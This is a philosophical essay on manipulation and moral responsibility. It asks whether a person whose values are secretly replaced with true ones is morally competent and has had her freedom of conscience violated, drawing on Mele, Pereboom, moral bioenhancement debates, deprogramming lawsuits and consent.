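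Cyr has a better argument based on Carl, another of Mele's characters, who has resolved to give up snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message at him that produces a medium-strength urge for a snack. Carl has such urges twice a day anyway and usually resists them, but this time he gives in. Mele and Cyr agree that he is responsible. But the manipulator's influence could get gradually stronger over a series of cases, until Carl is as helpless as Beth. On Cyr's view, Carl becomes less and less responsible over the series. Unless Mele adds degrees to his view, he has to say that Carl's responsibility vanishes at some particular point, which is hard to believe.

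On this view Nora deserves a little credit for helping the neighbour on her first morning, and would deserve more for doing the same a year later. But there is another possible reason why the woman with forty years' experience seems to deserve more. De Marco and Cyr report McKenna's suggestion that victims of manipulation are just as responsible as other people for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things. Nora would then deserve as much credit for helping as the other woman does, but the other woman may also deserve credit for having become someone who helps.

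Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, also thinks that manipulation can reduce blame without removing it, and he explains why we might wrongly suppose that no blame remains. His example is Billy, a good father of three children aged two, four and five. Manipulators secretly replace his values with selfish ones. Billy wakes before the children, considers going golfing and leaving them alone all day, finds the idea exhilarating, and goes. He could have stayed but had very little inclination to.

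For Björnsson, someone is to blame for a bad thing if it happened, in a normal way, because he cared less than morality demanded. Billy's new values may make it harder for him to care, so morality may demand less of him. An ordinary selfish father would also have reached this point through many earlier failures to care, and Billy has no such history. Billy is therefore less to blame than the ordinary father, but Björnsson thinks he is still to blame.

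Many people feel that Billy is not to blame at all. Björnsson compares this with how we explain a fire. If lightning burns down a house, most of us say that the lightning caused the fire, while a fire engineer may say that the cause was the lack of a lightning rod. Similarly, the manipulation is so remarkable that we treat it as the explanation of what Billy did, and his selfishness as only an intermediate step. When we focus on the fact that he could have stayed at home, he seems to blame again. Björnsson says he is torn himself. He also cites a survey, reported in Mele's 2019 book, that asked participants to rate their agreement that someone like Billy was responsible, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was a little over 3, not far below the midpoint, so a theory that holds such people partly responsible does not conflict with any firm public verdict.

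The same shift of attention can happen with Nora. Someone who has just heard about the neuroscientists will naturally say that the neighbour got help because of them. That is true, but it is compatible with saying that he got help because Nora saw he was in pain. A doctor's medical school is part of the reason she saves a patient, and we don't conclude from this that she didn't understand what she was doing.

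### Pereboom's argument and Dennett

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody deserves praise or blame if earlier causes determine everything we do. *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (Pereboom 2017) describes the first of the argument's four cases in full. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to kill White. He would not have killed White otherwise. Yet he meets the usual compatibilist conditions for moral responsibility. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, the desire is not irresistible, and his reasoning would have led him to refrain if his reasons had been different in certain ways.

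In the second case, as De Marco and Cyr summarise the argument, the manipulators program Plum in advance. In the third, he learns his egoism from the society he grows up in, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last. According to Pereboom, the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision each time.

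Mele's appeal to a radical change of values would excuse Sally but not Plum in the second case, where nobody replaces values that Plum already had. McKenna argues in the reverse direction, starting with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and if the cases really are alike, she has no decisive reason to deny it in the first case either. The first case may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Other critics observe that manipulation can seem to excuse people even when nothing determines their choice. In one such story, a woman changed in the way Sally was may kill either of two neighbours or lose consciousness, and nothing determines which until she decides.

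Pereboom and Daniel Dennett agree that people can shape, control and cause their actions even if earlier causes determine what they do, and that Plum has the general ability to refrain from killing. But Pereboom asks whether Plum could have exercised that ability *on this occasion*, and thinks many people would say no. He denies that Plum deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, the kind of desert he calls basic. Dennett replies to sceptics that his kind of free will can play all the valuable roles people have wanted free will to play. Pereboom answers that by this standard almost everyone, including himself, would count as a believer in free will. He reads Dennett as keeping the practice of treating people as deserving because it has good consequences, but in that case what we call deserved praise and blame may just be incentives.

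Dennett can also grant Caruso's point that a good coach or a brush with death only replaces one piece of luck with another. That is a serious point about what a person ultimately deserves, but it doesn't bear on whether she is competent. Plenty of people who were lucky in their teachers still know the subject.

Pereboom could also treat Nora as a moral agent under his own proposals. He rejects desert, but he keeps a kind of blame, understood as moral protest, that aims partly at improving the wrongdoer's character, and a kind of praise that strengthens good dispositions. Thanking Nora for her help would strengthen hers as well as thanking anyone else would strengthen theirs. Her case also differs from Plum's, because his neuroscientists intervene just as he begins to reason, while hers have finished by morning. If hers had to press a button whenever she faced a moral question, one could reasonably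 say that the ability to answer it belonged to the team.

### Good values and bad ones

Most of these cases involve people who become worse, and the same verdicts may not apply to people who become better. Some philosophers agree with Wolf that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. They can excuse Sally because her new values have taken that ability away. By the same reasoning, they should credit Chuck, who has just acquired it, and De Marco and Cyr cite Dana Nelkin and Ann Whittle as philosophers who do. But many people think Chuck deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame. If they are right, Wolf's account of responsibility is mistaken, but Chuck may still have acquired the ability.

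McKenna has suggested that for young children only the content of their first values matters, since some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. Mele allows that this may sometimes happen, for example when a child's values stop him from grasping moral reasons. The suggestion fits competence better than responsibility, because bad values can keep someone from recognizing other people's claims on her, while good values, together with an understanding of them, help her recognize those claims. Good and bad values can therefore affect competence asymmetrically even if praise and blame are symmetrical.

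People also have a motive for excusing Sally that doesn't apply to denying Chuck credit. Sally killed her neighbour, but she is also the psychologists' victim, and it seems unfair to make her suffer for what they did. Craig Agule, whom Cyr discusses, thinks we have mixed feelings about wrongdoers with bad histories because blame and sympathy are both appropriate but conflict. Praising Chuck would do him no harm, so sympathy cannot be why many people refuse to praise him. More likely, they refuse because his charity has no connection with anything in his life before that day. The word "praise" may also add to their reluctance. In an earlier paper on the subject, Mele uses "moral credit" instead, because "praise" suggests something loftier than being responsible for a good action.

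Mele's manipulators erase one set of values and put in another. A reader who thinks that the good Nora was there all along, and that the neuroscientists merely released her, has changed the story and is likely to judge it more kindly for that reason. In that version, the operation would resemble a treatment for depression, after which a woman may say that she feels like herself again.

Mele also considers making Chuck good by giving him a vivid vision of Plato's Form of the Good for a day. He declines to say whether Chuck would be responsible for the good deeds that followed, since he does not know how such a vision would work, but he insists that it is very different from implanting values. In the full case, the neuroscientists implant Nora's values, as Chuck's manipulators implant his, but they also enable her to see for herself why the neighbour's pain matters. To that extent she is responding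 to something real, as Chuck would be in his vision.

### Vaccination by force

If a nurse vaccinates a man against measles while two colleagues hold him down, they seriously wrong him, but he still becomes immune. Similarly, the child whose parents bullied her through piano practice can still play. According to step 5 of the objection, we cannot say the same about Nora's competence.

The objector's best reply is that competence, unlike immunity, requires a person to own her judgements, and that whether she owns them depends on their history. Judging is something a person does, and we expect her to answer for it, whereas the man's antibodies fight the virus without his help and nobody asks him to justify what they do. When Nora rings the hospital before opening her neighbour's letter, the judgement ought to be hers. If she is only carrying out what the neuroscientists decided she should think,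 then they have judged and she is their instrument, much as a calculator gives the right answer without being good at arithmetic. History matters in the same way to whether a banknote is money, since a perfect forgery has the same paper and ink as a genuine note but doesn't count because the central bank did not issue it.

This reply is right that competence has a feature immunity lacks. But the comparison with an instrument fits Plum better than Nora. Nora's neuroscientists never considered the letter or decided what she would do about it. Unlike a calculator, she can revise the values her designers gave her, and she might conclude that the whole team was wrong on some question.

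Athena's case is a problem for the appeal to ownership. If owning a judgement means having shaped the values behind it, Athena owns none of her judgements, and a child making his first moral judgements hardly owns his. If it means only that nobody has recently replaced one's values, Athena owns her judgements and Nora does not. But suppose Athena comes into existence with exactly the mind Nora has on the morning after the operation. Both see the man on the stairs, both understand why they should help him, and neither has done anything to shape the values she acts on. The only relevant difference is that Nora used to have callous values. It would be very strange if losing those values left Nora unable to tell right from wrong when Athena could.

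An objector who follows Mele faces a further difficulty. According to Cyr, Mele accepts that Beth can become responsible for acting on her implanted values. A year after the brainwashing, she has reflected on them and embraced them because they support what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers left alone. Nora may have no such unaltered value to start from, so she could take longer. But whatever she does to make her values her own, she will have to do it by weighing moral reasons with the abilities she woke up with. It is more natural to say that she was competent from the first morning and used that competence to make her values her own than to say that she acquired the competence by exercising it before she had it.

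The banknote is a poor comparison for a different reason. Being money is a status, like having a driving licence, and people can make a status depend on any history they choose. A woman with a forged licence may still drive very well, because the ability to drive is not a status. Someone could define "morally competent" as a status that no victim of brainwashing may hold. Step 5 would then be true, but it would no longer be about the ability to recognise what is right and be guided by it, which is what truth-based accounts try to explain.

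A person's history can still be good *evidence* about their moral competence. If the neighbour learns that strangers have operated on Nora's brain, he has reason to check how she judges and behaves now before he gives her the key to his flat.

The feeling that Nora's values are not really hers may be accurate even if it is not about her competence. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's view that our reactions to people like Sally track their lack of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. Nora had no part in deciding what sort of person she would become, and she has good reason to object to that. In the full case she can also explain why nobody should secretly operate on a sleeping woman's brain, whereas the Nora who stepped over her neighbour might not have cared if it had happened to someone else. If step 5 were true, she would not be competent to judge this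 wrong, even though she can explain why it is wrong.

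## What freedom of conscience protects when the imposed values are true

According to Step 4 of the objection, brainwashing violates freedom of conscience whatever values it produces. A defender of truth-based accounts may disagree when the values are true. She could argue that people want freedom of conscience because they want to find out what is right, and that giving someone the truth can hardly interfere with her search for it. A librarian who hands a reader the book he needs does not violate his freedom of inquiry. But the reader asked for the book, whereas Nora was asleep at home and did not ask for her new values.

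### Holding a conviction and acting on it

Human rights lawyers distinguish the freedom to hold a conviction from the freedom to act on it. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives everyone the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice, and to manifest it in worship, observance, practice and teaching. A state may restrict how people manifest their beliefs if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary to protect, for example, public health or other people's rights. It may never restrict the freedom to have a belief, as the UN's Human Rights Committee confirmed in its General Comment No. 22 (1993). Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise allows limits only on the freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs.

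Suppose a man believes that God wants him to beat his son. The police may stop him and a court may send him to prison, but neither may give him an injection that removes the belief.

In France and Germany, it is a crime not to help an injured person when one could do so safely. A court there might have fined Nora for stepping over her neighbour, which would have given her a reason to help him next time without making her care about him any more. The neuroscientists instead changed what she thinks about helping, without forcing her to help anyone, and so interfered with the part of freedom of conscience that the treaties protect absolutely.

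Even if the neuroscientists work for a government, it is not obvious which part of Article 18 they have violated. The article forbids *coercion* that would impair the freedom to have or adopt a belief, and the committee's examples include threats of force and criminal penalties, but nobody threatened Nora. However, the article also guarantees freedom of thought and conscience in general terms, and it would be odd if it barred a government from using fines to make a woman adopt a belief but allowed the government to operate on her to produce the same belief.

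The European Court of Human Rights mentioned brainwashing in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis was a Jehovah's Witness whom the Greek police had arrested more than sixty times for trying to convert people. In 1986 he and his wife visited a Mrs Kyriakaki and talked to her about religion. Her husband, the cantor at the local Orthodox church, told the police, and the Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism. The European Court held, by six votes to three, that Greece had violated his freedom of religion. It distinguished bearing Christian witness from *improper* proselytism, which might involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had not explained what was improper about his methods.

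The court's remark about brainwashing did not decide the Kokkinakis case, since nobody had accused him of it. But it shows that the judges thought brainwashing incompatible with respect for other people's freedom of conscience, and that they were concerned with his methods, not with whether his doctrines were true. They could hardly have considered the truth of his doctrines, because the Convention, as the court held in *Manoussakis v. Greece* (1996), leaves states no discretion to decide whether religious beliefs are legitimate. By this standard, teaching Nora her values is lawful and brainwashing her into them is not, even though she ends up with the same values in both cases.

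Freedom of conscience includes the freedom to *form* convictions, and someone who has formed none still has all of that freedom to lose. A defender might object that callous Nora had no convictions to violate, because she simply didn't care about injured people rather than believing on principle that they should fend for themselves. But imposing values on her could still violate her freedom to form her own. Similarly, if a boy's aunt has a faith installed in him while he sleeps, she cannot excuse herself by pointing out that he had never thought about God.

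### Deprogramming

People have tried to change adults' beliefs by force for their own good. From the early 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" because they thought a new religious movement had brainwashed their adult children. Ted Patrick, the best known deprogrammer, would seize the son or daughter with the help of a few strong men, drive to a house or motel, and attack the movement's teachings for days until his captive gave them up. He claimed to be restoring the free will that the movement had taken away, but his critics said he was doing what he accused the movements of doing.

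In 1977 a Californian judge gave several other parents temporary legal custody of their adult children, who belonged to the Unification Church, so that deprogrammers could work on them. In *Katz v. Superior Court*, the appeal court overturned the orders. It asked whether a judge who must decide if faith or "coercive persuasion" changed a person's life is not also judging the faith.

Jason Scott was an eighteen-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State. In 1991 his mother, who had left the church, hired a deprogrammer called Rick Ross. Ross's men dragged Scott into a van and held him for five days in a house by the sea. He pretended to give in, and when they took him to a restaurant to celebrate, he escaped and went to the police. A jury later awarded him nearly five million dollars.

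Courts have not accepted parents' good intentions as an excuse for forced deprogramming, but they have rarely had to decide whether changing someone's beliefs is wrong in itself. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), the Catalan police had taken members of a suspected sect to a hotel, where their families kept them for ten days of deprogramming. The European Court found that Spain had violated the members' right to liberty and saw no need to consider their freedom of religion separately.

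To find out whether the change of belief matters by itself, we have to set aside the van and the locked doors. Suppose Scott's mother had slipped a pill into his breakfast, and by lunchtime he had cheerfully left the church. Suppose also that the church's doctrines were false and hers were true. Most people would still think he had a complaint against her. The defender can ask what that complaint is, since Scott has lost only some false beliefs.

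### Whether force can produce belief

John Locke offered an answer in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), but it does not help Scott. Locke argued that a ruler can use only outward force, while true religion consists in inward persuasion. He wrote that the understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force", because only light and evidence can change what people think. A prisoner can recite a creed to avoid torture, but he cannot make himself believe it, and God does not accept a pretence. Locke concluded that persecuting people to save their souls is irrational.

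Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690. He agreed that force cannot convince anyone directly, but he thought it could do so "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. If the authorities fine a man every time he misses church, he may attend to avoid the fine, listen to the sermon because he has nothing else to do, and be persuaded by it.

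In *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), Jeremy Waldron sided with Proast on this point. A government that cannot make people believe something at will can still decide which books they can read, and they will then form their beliefs in the ordinary way from what is left. Waldron also complained that Locke's argument addresses the persecutor's foolishness but not the injury to the victim. If persecution worked, the argument would give the victim no grounds to object.

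Locke's argument applies only to brainwashing that fails, so it doesn't count against Nora's neuroscientists, whose method works. Proast's proposal is more instructive because it shows that someone can interfere with a person's convictions either by coercing her or by bypassing her judgement. If the neuroscientists had locked Nora in a lecture hall until she had heard all the arguments against callousness, they would have coerced her but left her to judge the arguments herself. In the full case, they bypassed her judgement without coercion. A person who values forming her own convictions has reason to object to both, but it would be strange to object only to the lecture hall, where she could at least have disagreed.

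### Mill on truths that nobody questions

John Stuart Mill's arguments in *On Liberty* (1859) against silencing opinions also bear on replacing them. He first argued that an authority that suppresses an opinion may be suppressing a truth, and can rule this out only by assuming that it is infallible. His objection to assuming infallibility still applies if we stipulate that Nora's new values are true. By this assumption he meant not merely feeling sure of something, but deciding the question *for others* without letting them hear the other side, which someone can do even when he is right.

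The neuroscientists decided the question for Nora, but Mill objected to deciding questions for others because people can rely on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it and have failed to refute it. Nora cannot benefit from being contradicted in the bare case, but in the full case she can listen to someone who thinks her neighbour should fend for himself, and change her mind if the argument is good. If she remembers her old life, she also knows the case for indifference from having been indifferent herself, unlike most kind people.

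Mill's other argument is about true opinions. If nobody ever contests a truth, people hold it as a "dead dogma", without knowing the grounds for it and eventually without feeling what it means. This describes Nora well in the bare case, where she lacks moral understanding, but the argument no longer applies once the neuroscientists have also supplied the understanding.

One argument in the third chapter of *On Liberty* holds up better. Mill allowed that someone might be guided onto a good path without using his own judgement, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He thought that our faculties, like muscles, develop only when we use them, and that we use them in choosing. The neuroscientists could reply that they gave Nora the faculties of a woman who has been choosing for forty years. But they still chose for her that she would become a person who cares about her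 neighbours, even if she can choose to remain one and can perhaps make every other choice in her life herself.

Mill thought society may compel people to perform certain acts of beneficence, such as saving another person's life, so he would not have let Nora do as she liked. He could therefore have approved of the French fine and still condemned the operation.

### Authorities that think they know

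Locke's *Letter* contains a further argument, which would apply even if force could change minds. There is only one way to heaven, he wrote, and princes disagree about what it is. If everyone had to follow the prince of her own country, most people would be lost, and a person's salvation would depend on her birthplace. When Proast insisted that rulers should use force only for the *true* religion, Locke replied that every ruler takes his own religion to be the true one.

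A similar exchange concerns *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to make people morally better. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that developing such methods is urgent because more and more people will be able to kill on an enormous scale, for example with biological weapons, and traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent such killing.

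In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow replies that any real programme would have to take sides on controversial questions, such as how much altruism matters compared with a sense of justice. If most citizens supported the programme, they would be imposing their view on the rest. The danger is greater if a minority runs it, which is quite likely because the programme's rationale is that ordinary people are not good enough. He also expects that making people docile would be much easier than making them respond to the right reasons, and that dictators would welcome scientific certification of their moral superiority. A society could safely use such a technology only if it had strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respected one another's rights, and Sparrow doubts that such a society would need it.

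These are excellent reasons for a law against doing what the neuroscientists did, even in a good cause. They may also best explain why judges refuse to ask whether a religion is true. But they don't explain what Nora lost. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road breaks a sensible rule without injuring anyone, and the defender can say the same of a team that knows what is right. To support step 4 as a claim about the full case, the objector needs a reason that would still apply if the neuroscientists could not be wrong.

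### The freedom to fall

Perhaps the freedom to hold *wrong* values is worth something in itself. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quotes God's claim in *Paradise Lost* that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris comments that even God could not have made falling impossible and still left us free. He argues that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", because people who are not free to fall do not choose the good.

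Harris recommends making people better by bringing children up to imagine themselves in other people's position, and he has no objection to improving people's general ability to think. A racist's hostility, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about other people, so education can correct it. But Harris worries about any measure that makes it impossible to act immorally, when we could make the action wrong and give people reasons not to do it.

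Persson and Savulescu think moral bioenhancement would leave people as free as before. If people can be free even when earlier causes determine what they do, the treatment only makes those causes lead them more often to do what they think is good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines what people do, the treatment can never be fully effective, because their freedom will limit it. A morally enhanced person would find certain acts impossible only in the sense that a good person already does, and would refrain for the same reasons.

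They are right about good people, as Wolf's swimmer, who could not help diving in, also shows. But their argument concerns people who do what they *take to be* good. It applies to a man who thinks he ought to give to charity but can never bring himself to do it, because the treatment would help him act on his own judgement. The neuroscientists instead changed Nora's judgement. A treatment that leaves people free to do what they think is right may still interfere with their freedom to decide what that is.

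Harris's argument also fits the full case poorly, though for a different reason. Nora can revise her values. If someone persuades her that she owes her neighbour nothing, she can go back to stepping over him, and presumably she can sometimes do so without being persuaded. She is as free to fall as anyone with a decent upbringing. This is less certain in the bare case, where it depends on how strong the neuroscientists made her new motives. So even if the freedom to fall is extremely valuable, brainwashing does not have to take it away.

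### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, tested the value of this freedom with a thought experiment about a "God Machine". Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe the machine as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a terrible act like murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene to prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft.

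Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine is not a form of moral enhancement, because it does not improve anyone's motives. It takes away people's freedom, and even their ability, to do certain things. But they think the machine does not make people who never consider murder any less free or praiseworthy. Harris had compared such people to a man in a room who does not know that the door is locked, an example from Locke, and pointed out that the man is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that if he decides to stay, he deliberates just as he would if the door were open, so he stays freely.

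Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with other examples. Suppose the government has secretly cancelled your passport. You are proud of your passport and the freedom it gives you, but you never try to travel, so you never find out. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that nobody has harmed you. Similarly, if the machine wiped out his Italian while he slept, he would have lost something even if he died before he had occasion to speak it.

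These positions are compatible because the man in the room stays there freely even though he is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu need only the first claim to show that he deserves credit for staying, and Harris needs only the second to show that he has lost something. They still disagree about how much it matters to lose the freedom to murder. In a passage quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson say that the loss, if it is one, is outweighed by the absence of victims. They also cite Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it requires such suffering.

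In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) draws on Aristotle to give Harris his strongest reason for accepting the wrongdoing that freedom allows. On this reading, living well consists in *acting* virtuously, and a choice matters morally because it can affect what happens. Under the God Machine, no murders will happen whatever anyone decides, so deciding not to kill makes no difference. Everyone therefore loses some of what makes a life go well, including people who would never hurt anyone.

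Pugh does not think this succeeds. Controlling whether I refrain from murder myself or the machine stops me may be enough for responsibility, even if no murder will happen either way. Murder and torture also prevent their victims from living well, so someone who cares about people's chances of acting virtuously has a reason to want the machine.

The machine affects people's convictions in a way that is easy to overlook. It leaves a murderous man's hatred in place but prevents him from acting on it by altering his decision and sometimes his memory. A man who has never killed anyone therefore cannot tell whether he never wanted to or wanted to and has forgotten. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the difficulty that people could not justifiably praise themselves or one another for refraining from terrible acts.

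Persson and Savulescu also imagine an elected assembly that reviews which acts the machine prevents. If its members were about to permit the killing of innocent people, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that Germans voted for Hitler. Perhaps the interference is justified, but a member who decides to permit such killing has reached a mistaken moral conclusion without trying to kill anyone, and the machine corrects that conclusion for him. Correcting his conclusion resembles what the neuroscientists did to Nora much more than stopping a murder does.

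### Little Alex

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors subject the violent young narrator, Alex, to the Ludovico technique. They give him a drug that makes him sick and force him to watch violent films, until he becomes nauseous whenever he is about to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses the bad may be in some way better than a man who has the good imposed on him.

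In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable*, Hauskeller (2017) argues that the chaplain has a point. A world without moral evil seems obviously better than one in which people are free to do evil and do it. To prefer the second world, we have to accept that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. Hauskeller defends this claim while admitting that it looks paradoxical.

Alex is a poor model for Nora, however. Pugh, following John McMillan, points out that the technique leaves Alex's power of moral choice intact, contrary to what the chaplain thinks. Alex still wants to be violent and begins to form the intention, but nausea then prevents him from carrying it out. Nora's operation resembles only Pugh's *revised* Ludovico technique, which would change Alex's emotions and motives so that he never decided to be violent.

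Much of what is horrible about Alex's treatment is therefore absent from Nora's case. His body works against his wishes, and he cannot even defend himself, whereas her actions match her wishes. But if the freedom to form convictions deserves more protection than the freedom to act on them, Nora has a stronger complaint than Alex in this one respect, because her neuroscientists changed her values while his doctors left him with his own, however bad.

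In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), John Danaher criticises Hauskeller for assuming that moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", something that changes the value of other things without having value of its own. Freedom makes an act of helping a stranger better and an act of torturing a stranger worse. If that is right, the torturer's freedom does not compensate for the torture, and a world with free torturers has no advantage over one without them.

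Danaher's view seems more plausible than Hauskeller's, at least for torture. Few people would think a murder slightly less regrettable on learning that the murderer had acted of his own free will. Danaher's view implies that Nora's freedom to be callous was worth nothing while she was being callous, so the objector should not base step 4 on the value of wrong choices. But the view doesn't help the neuroscientists much either. If freedom makes good acts better, Nora's help is worth most when she gives it freely, and it is still unclear whether a person is free when someone else has chosen her values.

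### One person's power over another

Sparrow thinks most of this debate leaves out a kind of freedom that depends on people's relationships to one another. Nora is free in this sense if her choices are her own rather than a reflection of someone else's will, and we can't determine that just by counting her alternatives or examining her brain.

Sparrow uses Jürgen Habermas's work to explain why moral education passes this test. A teacher who tells a pupil that cruelty is wrong must be prepared to justify it with reasons that the pupil should accept, and the pupil may answer with an argument good enough to change the teacher's mind. This requirement holds even when the pupil is too young to argue. A surgeon who alters someone's values treats her as an object and has to consider only whether the procedure works. Sparrow holds that teaching and surgery differ in this way even if they produce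 exactly the same changes in the brain.

His view therefore suits the full case, where comparing the results reveals nothing wrong. In the taught case, Nora might have convinced her acquaintance that he was being sentimental, but she had no chance to change the neuroscientists' minds. Hauskeller adds in a note that social pressures shape us all, but that we are normally "partners in a dialogue" and help to shape the world in turn.

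On the same view, a lightning strike that rearranged Nora's brain is different because, although it would change her values just as much, it would not put her in anyone's power. Savulescu and Persson point out that women are no less free than men for being more altruistic on average, and infer that making men equally altruistic would not reduce their freedom. Pugh notes that someone who holds the relational view can accept the point about women but reject the inference, because no third party made women more altruistic.

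Sparrow also argues that people are unfree under the God Machine even if it never interferes with them. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Likewise, a machine that can alter anyone's motives to prevent murder could alter them for any other purpose, so everyone is subject to its power.

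Pugh sets out this view sympathetically but thinks it leads to a dilemma. He starts from Neil Levy's parity principle, the principle that we should judge a way of influencing the mind by its benefits and drawbacks, not by whether it is biological. For a time, a US naval prison painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour made people less aggressive. The prisoners did not agree, and nobody offered them reasons. If the freedom that brainwashing violates is only moderately valuable, preventing serious harm to others will often outweigh it. If it is so valuable that nothing can outweigh it, and the paint violates it too, then painting a cell pink is a terrible wrong, which is hard to believe.

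Pugh allows that there may be a way out of the dilemma. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have suggested that people have more control over influences that reach them through the senses, since they can at least notice the colour of a wall. Nora's case also allows a simpler reply. The dilemma depends on the paint and the operation violating the freedom *to the same extent*, and they don't. A prisoner in a pink cell may be calmer, but he keeps the grudges and principles he came in with, whereas Nora's neuroscientists replaced everything she cared about. We can therefore object strongly to the operation and only mildly, or not at all, to the paint.

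The other half of the dilemma is harder for the objector. If Nora had been planning a massacre, many people would think the operation justified. But a justified act can still infringe someone's freedom, as imprisonment does. Nora, moreover, had done nothing worse than step over a man on the stairs. Step 4 requires only that the operation violated her freedom of conscience, not that such a violation could never be justified.

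How long the violation lasts depends on what the neuroscientists do next. If they keep their equipment and can return whenever they disapprove of her, Nora is in the position of Pettit's slave, even if they never come back. She can change her mind about her neighbour only because they allow it. If they destroy the equipment in the morning, they have no more power over her than anyone else. They have still wronged her, as the driver of a van wrongs a man he abducts and later releases. But from then on she can form, hold and revise her convictions without interference, and is better able to do so than the day before.

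## Consent to having one's values changed

Many people who find the full case appalling have little objection to the consented case, in which Nora asks for the same operation. If they are right, the secret operation violates Nora's freedom of conscience because she did not agree to it, not because acquiring values by surgery is wrong. Freedom of conscience includes the freedom to revise one's convictions, and Nora could claim to be using that freedom when she hires somebody to revise hers.

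Nora's consent doesn't affect what she can do the next morning. Apart from remembering that she asked, the consenting Nora has the same mind as the Nora who didn't consent, so if either knows what to do about the neighbour's letter, both do. Consent may affect how much credit she deserves, since Mele's condition for denying people credit covers only manipulation they didn't agree to. But asking for her convictions doesn't make her their author, just as hiring a ghostwriter doesn't make a politician the author of his memoirs. Anyone who thinks that only the consenting Nora is competent has to explain how consenting helps a person tell right from wrong. Consent is more promising as an explanation of step 4, the claim that brainwashing violates freedom of conscience.

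### Approval afterwards

Suppose that a month after the secret operation, the neuroscientists visit Nora, tell her what they did and ask whether she minds. She says she is delighted. She has made friends with her neighbour and is appalled that she used to step over him. The neuroscientists conclude that she has consented retroactively.

Nora's gratitude is weak evidence that the operation was good, because the operation would have made her grateful either way. If the team that taught its patient to despise weakness operated on her, she would thank them just as warmly. If she instead wished that the team had left her alone, that would be better evidence, because she would wish it despite everything the operation had done to make her content.

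People can also be glad of an outcome and still object to what caused it. If kidnappers hold a man for a day and he misses a flight that crashes, he may always be thankful that he missed it, but he did not consent to the kidnapping and has every right to go to the police.

Nora is also an odd person to cite in the neuroscientists' defence, because all her new moral beliefs are true. If it was wrong to operate on her without asking, and she has a belief about it, she now believes it was wrong. So she can assure the neuroscientists that they did nothing wrong only if that is true, or if they failed to give her the true belief on this point. She can still forgive them, but that would mean accepting that they wronged her.

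### What she would have said

Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking him, and they usually justify this by saying he would have agreed. Nora's neuroscientists could say the same about her. The justification works for the accident victim because he cannot answer and the surgeons have good evidence that he wants to live. The neuroscientists could have asked Nora, and the evidence suggests she would have said no.

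The neuroscientists might reply that Nora would agree if she were better informed. If they told her only facts that do not themselves settle any moral question, such as how much the neighbour's hip hurts and how long it takes to help him up, she might still refuse, since she never doubted that he was in pain. If they also made her appreciate that his pain gives her a reason to help, she would already have the values they want to install, and her agreement would count for no more than the thanks she gives them a month later.

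Ronald Dworkin made a related objection in the 1970s to John Rawls's theory of justice, which derives its principles from an agreement that people would reach in imaginary circumstances. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If it would be reasonable for someone to agree to something, there must be reasons in its favour, and we can consider those reasons directly without pretending that she has agreed. The reasons for changing Nora are that her neighbour would be better off and that her new values are true. These are good reasons for her to consent, but they don't remove the need to ask her.

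### Agreeing with the old values

The remaining option is consent beforehand. Callous Nora has to base that consent on the values she is about to lose, since she has no others. It is not obvious why she would agree, but perhaps she would do so because the neighbour's daughter offers to pay her, or because she has noticed that nobody invites her anywhere.

Consent does not need a noble motive. A man can validly agree to knee surgery because he wants to beat his brother-in-law at tennis. A poor motive for acquiring a value does not spoil the value either. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) gives the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by the other protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and leaves with much less hatred. His motives have improved, even though he went to the rally out of racism. Nora could likewise agree to the change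 for the money and wake up with genuine concern for her neighbour.

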